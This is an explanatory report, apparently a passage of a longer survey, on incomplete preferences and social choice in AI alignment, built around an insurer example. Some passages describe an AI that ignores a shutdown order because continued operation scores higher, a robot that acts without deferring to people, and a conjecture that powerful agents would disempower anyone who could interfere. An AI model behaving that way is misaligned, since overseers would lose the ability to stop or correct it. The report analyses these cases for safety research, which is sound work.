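Policies can be incomparable even when a person ranks every outcome. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli) gives an example with four trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) ranked from best to worst. One policy produces them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, and another with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 40% and 10%. If the trajectories have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy has the higher expected utility, 2.9 against 2.7. If the utilities are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second does, with 8.1 against 7.7. Both sets of utilities fit the ranking, because it gives the order of the trajectories but not how much better each is than the next.

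Drago and colleagues therefore count one policy as better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the person's ranking. This is easy to check when the ranking is complete, because the better policy must be at least as likely to produce the top trajectory, at least as likely to produce one of the top two, and so on down the list. In their example, these cumulative probabilities are 40%, 70% and 80% for one policy and 30%, 50% and 90% for the other, so neither policy counts as better than the other.

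With a partial ranking, a policy must pass this test for every way of filling in the gaps. Ten trajectories with no ranking among them can be put in more than 3.6 million orders. Drago and colleagues have found no fast general method and suspect that the problem is inherently hard. They show how to represent a partial ranking by a list of utility functions, as in a multi-utility representation. Finding the shortest such list is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. A faster method produces a list with as many functions as there are trajectories in the largest mutually incomparable group. Drago and colleagues call a policy "optimal" if no other policy dominates it, which this report calls "maximal".

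### Optimal policies without a reward function

Reinforcement learning finds optimal policies by maximizing reward, but Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) prove in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that a goal can have an optimal policy even if no reward function can express it. They study preferences between probability distributions over complete histories, and call a policy optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every situation that can arise.

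The theorem by Colaço Carr and colleagues assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, but it drops continuity and requires only the part of independence that they call consistency. Consistency means that if lottery X is at least as good as lottery Y, mixing each with the same third lottery must not reverse the ranking. Independence would also require a strict preference to remain strict after the mixing, whereas consistency lets it become a tie. For tasks of finite length with finitely many possible actions and observations, these conditions guarantee an optimal policy that never needs to choose at random.

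One of their examples concerns unacceptable risk. Applied to the insurer, it might describe a board that ranks any policy with some chance of bankruptcy below every policy with none, and compares risky policies only by how large that chance is. If neither A nor A+ could bankrupt the firm, the board prefers A+. But if each is mixed in equal proportions with the same reckless policy that could, both mixtures carry the same chance of bankruptcy, so the board is indifferent between them. This violates independence, so no reward function can express the board's preferences, but it is compatible with consistency, and an optimal policy exists. The theorem also covers a board that puts claims strictly first.

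Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that any policy is best from every situation. In a counterexample by Colaço Carr and colleagues, a certain action counts against a policy judged from the start, but counts in its favour once events have taken a particular turn. The best policy from the start never takes that action, so a system following it would do better to abandon it after reaching the turning point.

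The theorem assumes completeness, so it doesn't show that a board with gaps in its ranking has an optimal policy. The board whose weights run from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves C and D unranked, so no single reward function can express its preferences. But it still has an optimal policy, because it ranks A at least as high as every other policy.

### An assistant that learns from forced choices

An AI that learns what someone wants by watching her choose may misinterpret gaps in her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues study this in an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without initially knowing it. Their running example is an assistant that helps a retailer's employee decide on refunds. The robot can carry out its own recommendation, leave things as they are, or defer to the person, who may accept or refuse the recommendation.

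If the person never chooses wrongly, the robot loses nothing by deferring. But if she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about what she wants, it does better by deciding for itself. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility, but it sometimes did when it kept track of its uncertainty.

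Developers of language models commonly collect human preferences by showing people two answers and asking which is better, usually without letting them reply that they cannot compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes a rational person look mistaken. They suppose that she has two utility functions in mind and, when forced to choose, combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. The chance that she picks x over y is then roughly

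Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1−t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages over y on the two measures, t is her average weight on the first measure, and τ is the typical variation in that weight. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps a score of 0 to a probability of 50% and a large positive score to a probability near 100%.

Suppose the insurer's executive uses a weight that averages 0.5 and typically varies by 0.05. She almost always picks A+ over A, because A+ is better on profit and no worse on claims. She picks A over C half the time, and the formula gives her a probability of about 57% of picking A+ over C. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that A+ is slightly better than C and that she chooses wrongly about 43% of the time. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will adopt A+ whenever it can, without asking her. But she isn't making a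 mistake when she picks C, because she has no ranking of A+ and C.

As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. In a small demonstration, they recovered two hidden utility functions, up to changes of scale, from 100 simulated choices in which the chooser could keep more than one option. They also prove that, with this approach, none of the robot's other actions dominates deferring to a rational person.

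This does not establish the claim in the paper's title that safety "requires" incomplete preferences. The robot that never defers is certain of the person's utility, and a robot that learned from the same forced choices but remained uncertain might still defer. "Never dominated" is also a weak guarantee, because maximality lets the robot act without asking when it cannot rank deferring against acting alone.

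Benavoli and colleagues argue separately that an assistant needs lexicographic preferences, which put one goal strictly before another, if it is to obey an order to shut down. Suppose engineers give the insurer's AI a bonus worth $100m for stopping when told to. If it is running C, which earns $70m a year, two more years of operation are worth $140m, so it scores higher by ignoring the order. With a larger bonus, it would only take more years of operation for disobedience to score higher. An infinite bonus would give every obedient option the same infinite score, so the AI could not tell a good one from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues instead have it compare options on obedience first, and on everything else only when they tie. Like the ranking of a board that puts claims strictly first, this ranking has no gaps but violates continuity.

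Strict priority suits a shutdown order because the AI can tell whether it is complying. It works badly for goals that an AI can never be certain of meeting. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. If an insurer gave the same priority to never refusing a valid claim, its AI would pay every claim, including the fraudulent ones, because it could rarely be sure that a claim was invalid.

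## The view that "best" means chosen by a fair procedure

Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 leave the board with A, B and C, and its preferences don't determine which to choose. Policyholders and shareholders each have a complete ranking, but they disagree. Proceduralists think such cases have no hidden right answer. They hold that a policy is best for a group only if a legitimate procedure, such as a fair vote or negotiation, selects it.

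The decision cannot be left to the AI's operator alone. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and considers everyone it affects. A claims AI that ran C because shareholders wanted it would be directly aligned with them but would disadvantage policyholders.

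Ideal social alignment would require society to have complete preferences over everything the AI might do. Korinek and Balwit think this is unattainable, because no general method turns many people's rankings into one complete and rational ranking. In practice, they argue, society can settle only a partial ordering, consisting of the comparisons nearly everyone agrees on, and larger groups will agree on fewer of them. They call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ordering. If policyholders and shareholders made up all of society, the AI could run A, B or C, but not D. Where there is no such agreement, society may leave operators free to choose, or it may need a procedure for deciding.

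### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting, the obvious procedure, can fail with only three voters. Suppose three of the insurer's directors rank the undominated policies as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | A | B | C |
| Director 2 | B | C | A |
| Director 3 | C | A | B |

Director 1 cares most about claims. Director 2 thinks the firm needs at least $40m a year and, beyond that, wants to pay more claims. Director 3 wants the firm to be known either for low prices or for reliability, and dislikes anything in between. Each director's ranking is coherent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever policy the board adopts, two of the three directors would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

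In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. If there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings people might have.
- Collective rationality: the group ranking is complete and transitive.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
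- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the group always adopts regardless of everyone else's.

Every escape from the theorem gives something up.

| Condition given up | Procedure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Voting by points or by elimination | An option nobody wants can change the winner |
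| Transitivity | Majority vote on each pair | Cycles |
| Completeness | Ranking a pair only when everyone agrees | Anyone can block a ranking, so many pairs stay unranked |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority vote among people whose rankings fit a common scale | Fails if enough people's rankings do not fit |
| Non-dictatorship | One person decides | Nobody else counts |

Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering gives up completeness. Restricting the domain would help the insurer if everyone placed the policies on a scale from A through B to C, had a favourite, and liked the others less the further they lay from it on either side. Majority voting among an odd number of people with such preferences never produces a cycle. Directors 1 and 2 have such preferences, but director 3 ranks B, the middle policy, last. Another escape is to also collect how strongly people prefer one option to another, which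 Harsanyi's weighted sum uses and Arrow's framework leaves out.

### Voting on what an AI does

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should apply social choice theory, Arrow's field, which studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They mainly discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the AI to score highly on that reward. Somebody has to decide whom to ask, what they will compare and how to combine their replies. Conitzer and colleagues expect that deciding these things openly would make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. They also conclude, from research that followed Arrow's,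 that a group has to weaken Arrow's independence condition if it wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

RLHF already uses a procedure of this kind. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, at least if the developer has unlimited comparisons and the model can score each answer separately. Under the Borda count, an option earns one point on each ballot for every option ranked below it.

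Suppose policyholders have three votes on the insurer's policies and shareholders have two, with the same rankings as before (A, B, D, C and C, B, D, A). Under the Borda count, B wins with 10 points, followed by A with 9, C with 6 and D with 5. If the insurer removes D from the ballot, A wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. D's presence changes the winner even though every voter prefers B to D. With D on the ballot, policyholders could still get A by lying. If all three ranked D second and B third, A would win with 9 points to D's 8 and B's 7. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, if at least three options can win, any non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner without using chance sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences.

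Engineers can also change the voting rule unintentionally. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers and discard the rest as noise. That changes the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in majority votes. In the five-vote election, Copeland's rule selects A with or without D. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes choosing the rule deliberately. It constructs several loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes, and proves that each corresponds to a different classical voting rule.

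People could vote on whole policies instead of single answers, but there may be infinitely many policies, too many to list on a ballot. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies together form a geometric solid. They then adapt approval voting, the Borda count and other rules to measure volume instead of counting policies. A policy's rank for a stakeholder depends on the share of the solid's volume made up of policies she likes less. She could, for example, approve every policy in the tenth of the solid that she likes best.

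A vote can also determine an AI's objective while the AI is running. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, simulated a traffic light at a crossroads. When they trained it only to minimize the number of stops, it stayed green for one road permanently and left the cars on the other waiting. They then trained a separate model for each objective and polled the approaching drivers every five seconds. In one version, the objective with the most votes controlled the light, and in another, each objective was weighted by its share of the vote. They report better overall performance on speeds, stops and waiting times.

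Proportional voting would supply the weight w that the insurer's board could not justify. If 40% of voters chose claims over profit, w would be 0.4. But the winner would still depend on the units used to score claims and profit, which the vote would not determine. Korecki and colleagues avoid mismatched units by rescaling each model's scores before combining them, but the drivers did not vote on the rescaling method either.

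### Lotteries over policies

The three directors could also draw lots, with odds that reflect their votes. For two policies x and y, let M(x, y) be the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is a maximal lottery if, for every lottery q,

Σ p(x)q(y)M(x, y) ≥ 0

The sum runs over every pair of policies and measures how much voters favour a policy drawn from p over one drawn from q, on average. No other lottery therefore beats a maximal one. At least one maximal lottery always exists, by von Neumann's theorem on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Machine learning researchers also call a maximal lottery a von Neumann winner.

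In the directors' cycle, every majority wins by a margin of one third, and the maximal lottery gives A, B and C equal chances. Against A, this lottery is as likely to pick C and win as to pick B and lose. A lottery that gave A a one-half chance, and B and C one quarter each, would lose to C by an average margin of one twelfth.

If one policy beats every other in a majority vote, a maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In the five-vote election that policy is A, whether or not D is on the ballot. Adding D therefore leaves the result unchanged, whereas it changed the result under the Borda count. However, the shareholders' two votes have no effect on the result.

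Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They generated 2,048 comparisons of colours from an invented population. Two fifths of the population ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. After standard RLHF, the model almost always answered red, although most of the population preferred blue. When they left green out, it almost always answered blue. They trained another copy by self-play, which compares a model's answers with one another and trains it to give the ones people prefer. This copy answered blue with or without green. When the preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green. The experiment had only one question and three possible answers, but the results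 match the theory.

A maximal lottery uses only rankings, so it can be wasteful. Equal chances of A, B and C would earn an average profit of $40m and pay 58.3% of valid claims in full. A coin toss between A and C would earn the same average profit and pay 60% in full.

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues raise a different objection to von Neumann winners in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*. In their example, 60% of people prefer a self-driving policy built for comfort to one built for speed, so the comfortable policy is the von Neumann winner. But a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either policy alone, because the mixture is acceptable on both criteria. Overall comparisons between the two original policies cannot reveal this preference.

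Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately. A designer specifies a target set, meaning the combinations of scores that would be acceptable. The Blackwell winner is the lottery that comes closest to this set when it faces its most difficult rival:

π* = argmin over π of max over π′ of ρ(P(π, π′), S)

Here P(π, π′) lists the chance that π beats π′ on each criterion, S is the target set, and ρ measures the distance from P(π, π′) to S.

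For the insurer, the criteria are claims and profit, a tie counts as half a win, and the distance from the target can be measured as the larger of the two shortfalls. Suppose the target is a score of at least 40% on both criteria. No lottery can guarantee that. Against A, a lottery can at best tie on claims, by drawing A, so it would have to draw A at least 80% of the time to score 40%. For the same reason, it would have to draw C at least 80% of the time to score 40% on profit against C. The Blackwell winner is an even toss between A and C, which falls 15 points short. If the target is instead 45% on claims and 20% on profit, the Blackwell winner draws A three quarters of the time.

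Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 people to compare five simulated driving policies overall and on criteria such as predictability and collision risk. One policy was the von Neumann winner, and it also came first under all nine sets of fixed weights the researchers tried. They computed Blackwell winners for two target sets chosen in advance and showed them to 41 other people. Of these, 66% preferred one Blackwell winner to the von Neumann winner, but 71% preferred the von Neumann winner to the other Blackwell winner. The result therefore depends heavily on the target set, which the researchers leave to the designer. The driving mixtures switched policy every 18 time steps, so viewers saw a blend of styles. An insurer that drew one policy a year, by contrast, would treat customers very differently from one year to the next.

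### Bargaining

Negotiation, unlike voting, takes account of what each side would get if there were no agreement. John Nash published the best-known model in 1950. It selects the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallback:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

For the insurer, u₁ is the policyholders' utility and u₂ the shareholders', and d₁ and d₂ are what each group gets without a deal. Neither group accepts less than that. Nash proved that, when the parties can use lotteries, only this solution satisfies four conditions. No alternative makes one party better off without making the other worse off, and parties in identical positions are treated identically. The solution also does not depend on the units of utility, and it stays the same if options that were not chosen are removed.

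A product favours balanced outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first answer has the higher product. Unlike the weighted sum, a product also gives the same ranking when the units change. Measuring profit in units of $10m, for example, would divide every product by ten.

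With utilities still measured in percentage points of claims paid and millions of dollars of profit, the result depends on what happens if the two groups fail to agree.

| Policy | No deal is worth (0, 0) | Insurer can earn $30m without a deal | Policyholders can get 50% of claims paid elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | shareholders refuse | 400 |
| B | 2,200 | 550 | 200 |
| C | 2,100 | 1,200 | policyholders refuse |
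| D | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash solution is B if both groups get nothing without a deal. It is C if the insurer could earn $30m anyway, perhaps by selling a different kind of contract, and A if policyholders could move to a rival that pays 50% of valid claims in full. Each undominated policy is the Nash solution for some fallback, and the procedure does not determine which fallback to use. The fallback may reflect unequal power, because a party that can easily do without a deal gets more.

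Allowing lotteries also changes the answer. With a fallback of (0, 0), a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C pays 50% of claims and earns $50m on average, and the product of 2,500 is higher than B's.

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a system that uses Nash's solution and several alternatives to make decisions about individual cases. For each stakeholder, a model learns to predict how desirable an action and its outcome would be. Another model predicts the outcome of each possible action. Together, these predictions give every action an expected reward for each stakeholder. The system then combines these rewards using rules such as Nash bargaining, maximizing the worst-off stakeholder's reward, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which maximizes the smallest share that any party receives of its greatest possible gain.

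Vineis and colleagues tested this on two existing datasets. In one, a lender could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the stakeholders were a bank, an applicant and a regulator. The other came from an experiment on home visits for infants, with a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent as stakeholders. Strategies focused on prediction or on one party tended to do well on accuracy and similar measures but worse on fairness between demographic groups. The compromise rules did better across a broader range of measures. In the lending case, better predictions improved accuracy and profit without clearly changing how the compromise rules compared, and performance and fairness conflicted more when stakeholders were more self-interested.

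Vineis and colleagues wrote the stakeholders' rewards themselves and added random noise, and no actual bank, applicant or parent took part. The experiments therefore show how the rules behave, but not whether the people concerned would accept them. The system also selects among the rules by a weighted sum of measures such as accuracy and fairness, and somebody has to choose those weights.

### Choosing between procedures

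The main objection to proceduralism is that different fair procedures produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots and three options. The options could be the insurer's undominated policies. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A.

| Procedure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | C wins, 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
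| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places, then count again | A wins, 12 votes to 11, after C drops out |
| Ranked pairs | Where majorities form a cycle, ignore the narrowest | B wins, because A's majority over B is the narrowest |
| Maximal lottery | Draw from the odds that no other lottery beats | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |

Every policy wins under some respectable rule, and the Borda winner has the smallest chance in the lottery. The result of bargaining also depends on the rule chosen. If lotteries are allowed and the fallback is (0, 0), the insurer pays about 56% of claims and earns about $44m under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, compared with 50% and $50m under the Nash solution. An insurer that wanted C could look for a procedure that selects it and call the result fair.

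A proceduralist can accept all this and reply that fairness depends on when and how the group adopts its procedure. If stakeholders agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour, the losers have a reason to accept the result, even though another rule would have given a different one. Halpern and colleagues come close to this position when they describe AI alignment as finding fair principles for incorporating the values people actually hold. They also point out that social choice theory makes each rule's properties explicit, so people can compare rules before adopting one.

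Under this reply, the parties may not choose a procedure for its result, but they still need a way to agree on one. Policyholders and shareholders already know that one vote per person would probably favour policyholders and that one vote per share would favour shareholders. A vote on the voting rule would need its own rule. This regress usually stops only when the parties accept that an institution, such as a legislature or a regulator, has the authority to set the procedure. The resulting decision would give the insurer a policy to run, but it would not make A and C comparable. An executive who could not rank them before the decision might still be unable to afterwards.

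## The view that optimality is the wrong standard

Suppose a regulator ends the dispute between policyholders and shareholders by ordering the insurer to run A. The engineers could then score the AI so that A ranks first, and call the AI optimal when it behaves as A requires. Some critics would object however fair the regulator's procedure was. They think a score that ranks every pair of outcomes misrepresents human values, so a high score is the wrong test for a system whose decisions seriously affect people.

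### Principles that form a cycle

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers have proved that several sets of plausible principles in this field are inconsistent. Gustaf Arrhenius proved one such theorem using four principles, which the populations below illustrate. The welfare levels are invented, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

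| Population | Who exists | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| W | one million people | 100 |
| X | the same million and a vast number of others | 101 for the million, 1 for the others |
| Y | as many people as in X | 2 |
| Z | as many people as in X | 3 |

X seems at least as good as W, because the original million people are better off and the additional people have lives worth living. Y seems at least as good as X, because a vast number of badly-off people gain, far fewer well-off people lose, and everyone ends up equally well off. Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off and still equal. By transitivity, Z is better than W. But many people also believe that some very happy population, which could be W, is at least as good as any population whose members all have lives barely worth living, such as Z.

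No complete ranking fits all four comparisons. Eckersley concludes that engineers should not give a complete ranking to any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time or assesses defendants in court cases. Training the system on human judgements would not solve the problem, because people who compare such outcomes two at a time will express the same conflicting principles.

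A partial order can avoid the contradiction by leaving some pairs unranked, but Eckersley proves that leaving one pair unranked is never enough. Suppose a system accepts the comparisons between W and X, X and Y, and Y and Z, and tries to leave only W and Z unranked. Transitivity still makes Z better than W, which violates the principle that favours W. The system has to leave at least one more of the four pairs unranked, such as X and Y.

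His other result concerns a system that assigns each complete ranking a probability of being correct. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the principles' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be ¼ or more. For a cycle with n steps, at least one principle has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken.

Being more confident about some steps makes the remaining one worse. Suppose the system gives each of the first three comparisons a probability z of being right. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is then at most 3(1 − z), and whenever all three are right, W cannot be at least as good as Z. The chance of breaking the fourth principle is therefore at least

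1 − 3(1 − z)

If z is 90%, this is 70%. Setting z at 75% reduces the largest of the four risks to 25%, the lowest the system can achieve. The three directors whose votes formed a cycle are an example of the limit for n = 3. If each director's ranking has a one-third chance of being correct, each majority verdict has a one-third chance of being wrong.

Eckersley lists six things an agent might do when its ranking doesn't determine which option is better. The right-hand column applies them to the insurer's choice between A and C.

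| Response | For the insurer |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Policyholders wait for their money |
| Ask for human supervision | The board has to choose, though it has no ranking either |
| Choose randomly | A coin toss decides how the insurer treats its customers |
| Search harder for a clearly preferable action | A new policy might beat both, but none of the existing ones does |
| Treat the options as equally good | A+ would then have to be better than C, which the executive denies |
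| Do research to break the tie | This helps if the board lacks information |

He admits none of these is ideal but expects some to be workable in particular applications. Probabilities allow more flexible rules. For instance, a system could take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

Someone who believes in a single best option can reply that the theorem only forces people to give up one of the four principles. Ranking populations by total welfare puts Z first and W last. It also implies that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than any very happy one. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion, and some accept it. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this conclusion into a high-stakes system while people disagree so widely about it. The disagreement is a good reason for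 caution, but it does not show that every complete ranking is mistaken. Eckersley also says that his probabilities could describe ignorance of a ranking that is ultimately correct, in which case an optimal action may exist without anyone knowing which it is.

The theorem also does not apply directly to the insurer. Its board can prefer more claims paid at the same profit, and more profit at the same level of claims, without creating a cycle. Every weight between 0 and 1 respects both principles. Eckersley expects similar contradictions among other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and suspects that there are more of these theorems about happiness only because mathematicians have studied it for longer. But someone would still have to show that claims and profit lead to such a contradiction.

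He worries about more than contradictory principles. He conjectures that a powerful agent certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower others who might interfere, whereas an agent uncertain of its objectives would try to disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either conjecture.

### Options on a par

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that AI systems should ask for human input when they face hard choices, her term for choices between options that are "on a par". Such options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good, so parity would be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Typically each option is better in some respects, and the two differ in kind but are similar in overall value. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that neither ignorance nor the lack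 of a common measure explains such cases, and that the options are not incomparable.

Whether A and C are on a par affects how the insurer may choose between them. If the executive lacked information or could not compare the policies at all, Chang would allow her to toss a coin. If the policies are on a par, Chang says that their relation to each other could not justify a coin toss, although an outside consideration, such as a shortage of time, might.

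*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) instead treats the uncertainty about values in AI development as a problem of vagueness. If the insurer's only difficulty were that "fair treatment" is vague, then on Chang's account the board could settle it by arbitrarily adopting a more precise definition.

Goodman (2021) explains in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* what Chang thinks people should do instead. Some reasons come from facts about the options, such as how many claims A pays. When those reasons do not settle the choice, a person can commit herself to a feature of one option, and her commitment becomes a new reason for choosing it. An executive who commits herself to keeping the firm's promises gains a new reason to run A. She could also "drift" into A, which means choosing it intentionally without making such a commitment.

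Goodman argues that a person's preference between two options may remain undetermined until she chooses. If he is right, the reward function that a system tries to infer from her behaviour may not exist yet. He also concludes that the reward hypothesis fails for hard choices, because with scalar rewards one option can only be better than, worse than or equal to another, with no room for a fourth relation.

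Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates. Its designers might want men and women to have the same chance of being recommended, or want this only for those who would be good at the job. Goodman cites a survey that found more than twenty definitions of fairness in machine learning, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions are generally incompatible. He thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before engineers can build it into the algorithm. In his view, delegating that decision to an AI would be impossible and wrong.

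Chang is more willing to let machines make decisions, if designers teach them to recognize hard choices. Wang quotes her as saying that a machine facing one "should halt its processing and await human input". In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she draws a comparison with children who follow their well-meaning parents' advice on everything. None of the resulting choices need be bad, but the children become the people their parents wanted them to be. She concedes that redesigning AI to avoid this would be expensive.

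The insurer may not have to accept that drawback for every claim, because people can commit themselves in advance. The board could choose A after a long debate and have engineers train the AI to follow it. The AI would then maximize an objective that people had chosen, just as Goodman wants people to choose a definition of fairness before engineers build it in. His argument therefore restricts who may set the objective, but the insurer can still optimize once the board has set it. The board would need to return to the question only when new kinds of claim raised choices it had not considered.

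Commitment also works better for a torn individual than for people who disagree. If the executive commits to profit, she may gain a reason to run C, but policyholders, who have made no such commitment, gain no reason to accept fewer payouts. They can still ask what gives her the authority to decide for them.

### What an optimizer can recognize

Wang agrees that current AI agents cannot deal with hard choices, but criticizes both Chang and Goodman. Chang does not say whether she means language models that give advice or algorithms that make decisions themselves. Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT. An advanced language model asked about a hard choice will probably say it is hard and explain why. Wang also points out that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without requiring it to recognize hard choices, so Chang needs to explain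 why AI should be different. Because no current AI responds to reasons, defining hard choices as those where reasons run out gives a poor test for it. Wang also complains that neither Chang nor Goodman offers a constructive proposal, but this is less fair to Chang, who asks designers to make machines flag hard choices.

Wang bases the argument on optimization instead. Wang argues that an optimizer cannot tell whether two options are incomparable, and calls this the Identification Problem. Neither a weighted sum nor a dominance calculation can show incomparability. Measuring the AI's hesitation does not help either, because the AI might give A and C equal probabilities when they are equally good, when it lacks information or when they are incomparable.

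According to Wang, this causes three problems. The "blockage problem" is that many moral views do not supply exact weights. If all experts in ethics were certain that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness were permissible, they would agree that some choices were hard, and an AI that ranked every pair of options would be misaligned with all of them. Moral theories with a strict formula, such as pure utilitarianism, largely avoid the problem, but few people working on alignment adopt them.

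According to Wang, the "untrustworthiness problem" is that we might be reluctant to entrust important decisions to an AI that never finds a choice hard. Wang compares this to our reaction to a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the student had found this easy, we would suspect that something was wrong with him. Such reluctance is weaker evidence of a fault in the AI, since people may distrust a system that makes good decisions, and a language model can describe a choice as hard without treating it differently.

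The "unreliability problem" arises when developers train an AI on people's choices. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, her choice alone does not show whether she prefers it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it only after deliberating. Benavoli and colleagues proposed letting people report that two options are incomparable, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on trained experts would make the answers less representative.

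Wang thinks engineers might solve the Identification Problem with an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. If every model scores one option higher, the AI prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the AI is indifferent, and if the models rank them differently, it treats the choice as hard. For the insurer, two models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would be enough. Both score B above D, but they rank A and C differently, so the AI would treat the choice between A and C as hard. The rankings still differ when A+ replaces A, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Formally, the ensemble is a multi-utility representation like the one Dubra and colleagues studied, with each reward model as one of the utility functions.

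This narrows Wang's claim that systems designed as optimizers cannot identify incomparable options. Each model in the ensemble is an ordinary scalar reward that an optimizer could maximize, and the AI only has to compare how they rank the options. A system cannot represent incomparability with a single complete ranking, but optimization that looks for undominated options under several weights does not have this limit. Wang's argument therefore counts against requiring an AI to find an option at least as good as every other, but not against requiring a maximal one.

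What the models' disagreement means also depends on why the designers included several weights. Suppose engineers believe that exactly one weight is correct and use 0.4 and 0.6 because they do not know what it is. The models will disagree about A and C as before, but now because of the engineers' ignorance. Wang accepts that uncertainty about a correct weight differs from there being several permissible weights, and says that the ensemble should represent the second. But the AI cannot distinguish the two situations from the scores. The designers must already know which one they are in, so the ensemble can apply their judgement to new cases but cannot discover that the insurer's values are incomparable.

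Even an AI that recognized a hard choice would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. It could choose by tossing a coin, but it still would not prefer the option it chose. People sometimes resolve hard choices by changing their priorities. Sartre's student might think about what he owed his mother until he came to prefer staying, which would change him as a person. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot revise their aims this way. Some systems can adjust their own reward models, but only within frameworks that people designed for human purposes.

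Wang does not conclude that anyone should build an AI that can change its own aims. Such an AI might adopt aims that conflict with its users' aims, and its decisions might become harder to explain. Waiting for a person is not always practical either, since a self-driving car cannot consult its passenger about every hard choice. Random selection may be unsuitable if people ever want to hold AI agents accountable for such choices, because it breaks the link between the agent's internal state and its decision.

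The insurer has less reason to want an AI that revises its own aims. Its board has time to deliberate about A and C before the AI handles any claims, and policyholders can hold the company responsible for the result.

### Norms for a role

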